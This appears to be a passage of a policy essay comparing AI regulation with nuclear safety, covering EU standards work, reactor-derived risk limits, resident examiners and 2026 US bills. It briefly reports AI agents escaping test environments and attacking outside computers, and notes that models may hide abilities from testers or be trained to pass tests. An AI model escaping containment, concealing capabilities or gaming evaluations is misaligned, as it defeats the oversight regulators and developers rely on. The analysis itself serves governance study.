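The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Commission wanted consensus standards for these uses. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has accepted, the law presumes that the company complies. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects by April 2025.

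Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. Its draft on quality management did not reach public comment until October 2025. That month the two bodies assigned a small group to finish the most delayed drafts and allowed publication after one successful vote instead of the usual two. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

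The committee had a difficult assignment. It began before legislators had agreed on the final text of the Act, and it had to write about fundamental rights, which engineers who standardize machinery had never needed to do. It could not simply adopt the existing international standards, because they treat risk as anything that might affect an organization's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to other people. Volunteers did most of the work and had to reach consensus.

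In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 percent of the committee's 143 volunteer members worked for companies or consultancies. American rules for nuclear standards would allow that share only if no single interest, such as manufacturers, held more than a third of the seats.

International work takes place in a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, where each participating country has one vote and national delegations again draw heavily on industry. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organization. Auditors can certify companies to it, and several AI developers have been certified. But each company chooses its own risk criteria, so a certificate shows that the company has a process for managing risk but shows little about how much risk it takes. The committee's guidance on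 AI in safety functions is more specific, but it was written for machines such as industrial robots rather than general-purpose models.

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that lets users decide how much risk is acceptable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. To speed up consensus standards, NIST has begun writing "zero drafts", early texts that it gives private committees as starting points.

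The White House finalized a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Secrecy makes sense for some tests, since developers could train a model to pass them, but it is harder to justify for the whole framework because outsiders can't tell whether the government is asking for too little.

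### A reactor limit for AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. Most then chose thresholds based on a model's abilities, such as how well it can help someone make a weapon, and did not state a probability of harm. Buhl and colleagues did use a probability in their safety-case sketch, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a limit of 1 in 100 million per year on the risk of human extinction.

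It is tempting to borrow a limit that a regulator has already defended. The NRC's safety goals imply that a reactor should add no more than 5 in 10 million per year to a neighbor's risk of early death. An AI model has no neighborhood, so suppose the limit applies to everyone on Earth. With 8.2 billion people, it allows

8,200,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 4,100 deaths per year

The same average can come from disasters of very different sizes.

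| Deaths in each disaster | How often the limit would allow it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About four times a year |
| 1 million | Once in 240 years |
| 100 million | Once in 24,000 years |
| Everyone | Once in 2 million years |

*Each row assumes that this is the only kind of disaster.*

The reactor limit looks strict because few people live close to a plant, but it is lenient for a technology that puts everyone at risk. It would allow an industry to kill 1,000 people every three months, which few people would accept. At the other end of the table, it would allow a risk of extinction 50 times Russell's figure.

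The calculation also assumes a single limit for the whole AI industry. The NRC applies its objective to each plant. If ten AI developers each received the full allowance, the total allowed would be 41,000 deaths a year. A limit for each model would let a company increase its allowance by releasing more models.

There is also no special reason to start with the American number. Britain's upper limit on the risk of death for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 per year, which would allow 820,000 deaths a year worldwide. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants are much stricter about large accidents. They limit the yearly frequency of an accident to 0.001 divided by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 1,000 people may happen no more than once in a billion years. The American limit, applied to the world, would allow such an accident four billion times as often.

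Regulators also have to decide which deaths to count. If a criminal uses AI in an attack that would have happened anyway, the AI may not have caused any additional deaths. If AI helps researchers develop a drug that saves 10,000 people a year, a regulator could subtract those lives from the death count or treat them as irrelevant to safety. A count of deaths also leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

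These are choices about values, so a legislature or a public agency should make them openly. If a number is hidden in a company's framework or copied from another industry, everybody can avoid arguing about those values. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use such limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the direct basis for deciding whether to release a model. That seems right for now. A company would at least have to explain why a 50 percent score on a weapons test is the right threshold.

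### American proposals in the fall of 2026

Americans began to propose much stricter rules after a summer in which AI agents repeatedly escaped their test environments and some attacked outside computers. On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies (letter posted by ARI, 2026).

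The White House chose voluntary commitments. On September 29 companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force in charge has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do this and to form internal safety teams by the same date. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against except the companies' own policies.

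David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 model releases. He blamed the recent failures on fast, loose work and thought the era of trial and error was over. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning."

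His account is good evidence about how a leading lab works, and he asks for defense in depth. But if the same hurried team builds the model, its monitor and its sandbox, the hurry could cause all three to fail together.

On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an AI governance framework, described in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Experts at NIST would write measurable, enforceable standards, and developers could not release a covered model before an independent audit. Systems that can improve themselves would get closer review, and open models would have their own standards. This resembles nuclear regulation, under which a reactor's owner must prove it is safe before starting it up.

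### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, borrows from nuclear practice most directly. It would give NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

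The paper uses the Energy Department's system for sorting its own nuclear facilities as a model. An accident at a Category 1 facility could seriously harm people outside the site, one at a Category 2 facility could harm people elsewhere on the site, and one at a Category 3 facility would harm only those close by. Analysts assign most categories by the amount of radioactive material in the building. Under the department's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in Category 3, and 900 grams put it in Category 2.

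These categories are a good model for AI rules because assigning one does not require estimating the probability of an accident. AI regulators could similarly categorize systems by what they could do if their safeguards failed, and consider the likelihood of failure later. But an AI system's abilities are harder to measure than a quantity of plutonium. Anyone with the right equipment can weigh plutonium, and 8.4 grams will not increase to 900 overnight. The abilities testers find in an AI system depend on how they question it and which tools they give it, and the system may hide some of them.

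The paper also proposes placing a team of federal examiners inside each leading AI company, with full access to its facilities and models. They would check safeguards while the company builds a model and would deal only with national security, not business decisions or content moderation. Large banks have such examiners, and the NRC has traditionally kept at least two resident inspectors at every plant. It moves them after seven years to keep them from becoming too friendly with the people they inspect.

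Resident examiners would suit AI well because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before outsiders see it. But an NRC inspector works for an agency that can shut down the plant. The paper proposes giving AI examiners access but doesn't mention any power to stop a release. It proposes penalties mainly for military and intelligence work, where companies that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

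### Three bills

By early December, members of Congress had drafted three bills that do include such a power. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Safety standards | Who tests the model | Nearest nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | Resident inspectors |
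| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent verification organizations | Operating license |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal standards | Independent verification organizations | Peer inspection, backed by a regulator |

*The last column is this comparison's own addition.*

The July version of the FRONTIER Act illustrates the risk of not setting a limit. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe. If the government doesn't define that phrase, verifiers will, and developers will prefer to hire the lenient ones.

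The SAFE AI Act goes beyond anything in reactor law. The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. The NRC has never had to regulate how quickly reactors become more powerful. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

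None of the three would override stronger state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell's framework written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law must override them because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Nuclear law partly supports him. Federal law bars the states from regulating the radiation safety of reactors, though the Supreme Court has let them refuse new plants on economic grounds and let injured people sue under state law. But Congress gave that exclusive role to an agency that licenses and inspects every plant. If Congress overrode state AI laws without creating an equally strong federal regulator, it would leave out the more important part of the nuclear arrangement.

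A report commissioned by California's governor in November proposed emergency shutdown orders and independent monitors in AI labs, and the governor-elect has promised to work on its recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them 56 seats in the Senate, short of the 60 they usually need to pass a bill, and the president can veto what they do pass. Any federal AI bill therefore needs Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy.

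### Objections and replies

Reactor limits are based on well-understood physics, and AI has no equivalent. Engineers can justify a limit of about 1,200°C for zirconium fuel tubes because they know how zirconium reacts with steam at that temperature. No one knows what harm to expect from an AI model that scores 50 percent on a test of weapons-related ability. Supporters of regulation can reply that the early reactor rules on distance and containment were also crude, and were written long before anyone could simulate a meltdown. An AI regulator could begin with similar barriers, such as keeping a model offline during training. This answers the claim that regulation must wait for better science, but it doesn't justify precise risk limits.

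Copying is a more serious difficulty. A reactor stays where its owner built it, and the NRC can order it to shut down. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a thief steals them, no regulator can recall every copy. Many researchers would therefore control advanced chips, which are physical objects from a few manufacturers. Hatz reports a warning from within this research that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The best reply is to put the strictest check before the step nobody can undo, which means testing models before release and guarding their weights closely. A national license would still do little about a capable model that somebody publishes abroad.

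General-purpose models also have no fixed list of uses, so a regulator can't write a complete set of design-basis accidents. Hazard levels partly avoid this problem because they are based on dangerous abilities instead of uses, as with the four dangers in the EU's Code. The drawback is that a danger outside those four may get much less attention, as tsunamis did at Fukushima.

Nuclear regulation has dealt with attackers as well as accidents since the 1970s. Critics often overlook this when they object that reactor safety deals with accidents, while people will misuse AI on purpose. The NRC's "design-basis threat" specifies how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat, what weapons they carry and what help they might have from an insider. The details are secret. The owner doesn't have to defeat a hostile country's army, because that is the government's job. About every three years, a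 trained team stages a mock attack on each plant.

An AI regulator could also define the attackers a company must withstand, without estimating how likely an attack is. It might specify ten skilled people with $1 million and six months, and require that a red team with those resources fail to steal a model's weights or get past its safeguards. Companies would then know what they had to defend against, and governments would know which attackers they had to handle themselves. The method would protect AI less well than it protects reactors, because thousands of people can probe a public model from home, and the first to find a weakness can tell the rest. An attacker on a plant has to come in person and will probably get only one attempt.

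The last common objection is that rules and standards take too long to write. After the Reactor Safety Study, American engineers took 27 years to publish a standard for such studies, and the NRC took seven years to write Part 53 after Congress asked for it. An AI standard that took even three years would describe models that nobody used anymore. The EU's experts finished their Code faster, in about ten months, partly by letting the companies decide the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable.

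To limit industry's influence over standards committees, company engineers could help write the test methods but should not decide what result is good enough. They know the most about how to test a model, but their employers profit from lenient standards. Revising standards often would also have costs, as it did for half-built American reactors in the 1970s. But an AI developer can usually repeat a test in days or weeks, so regulators could update AI standards every year at much less expense, provided they gave notice before a long training run began.
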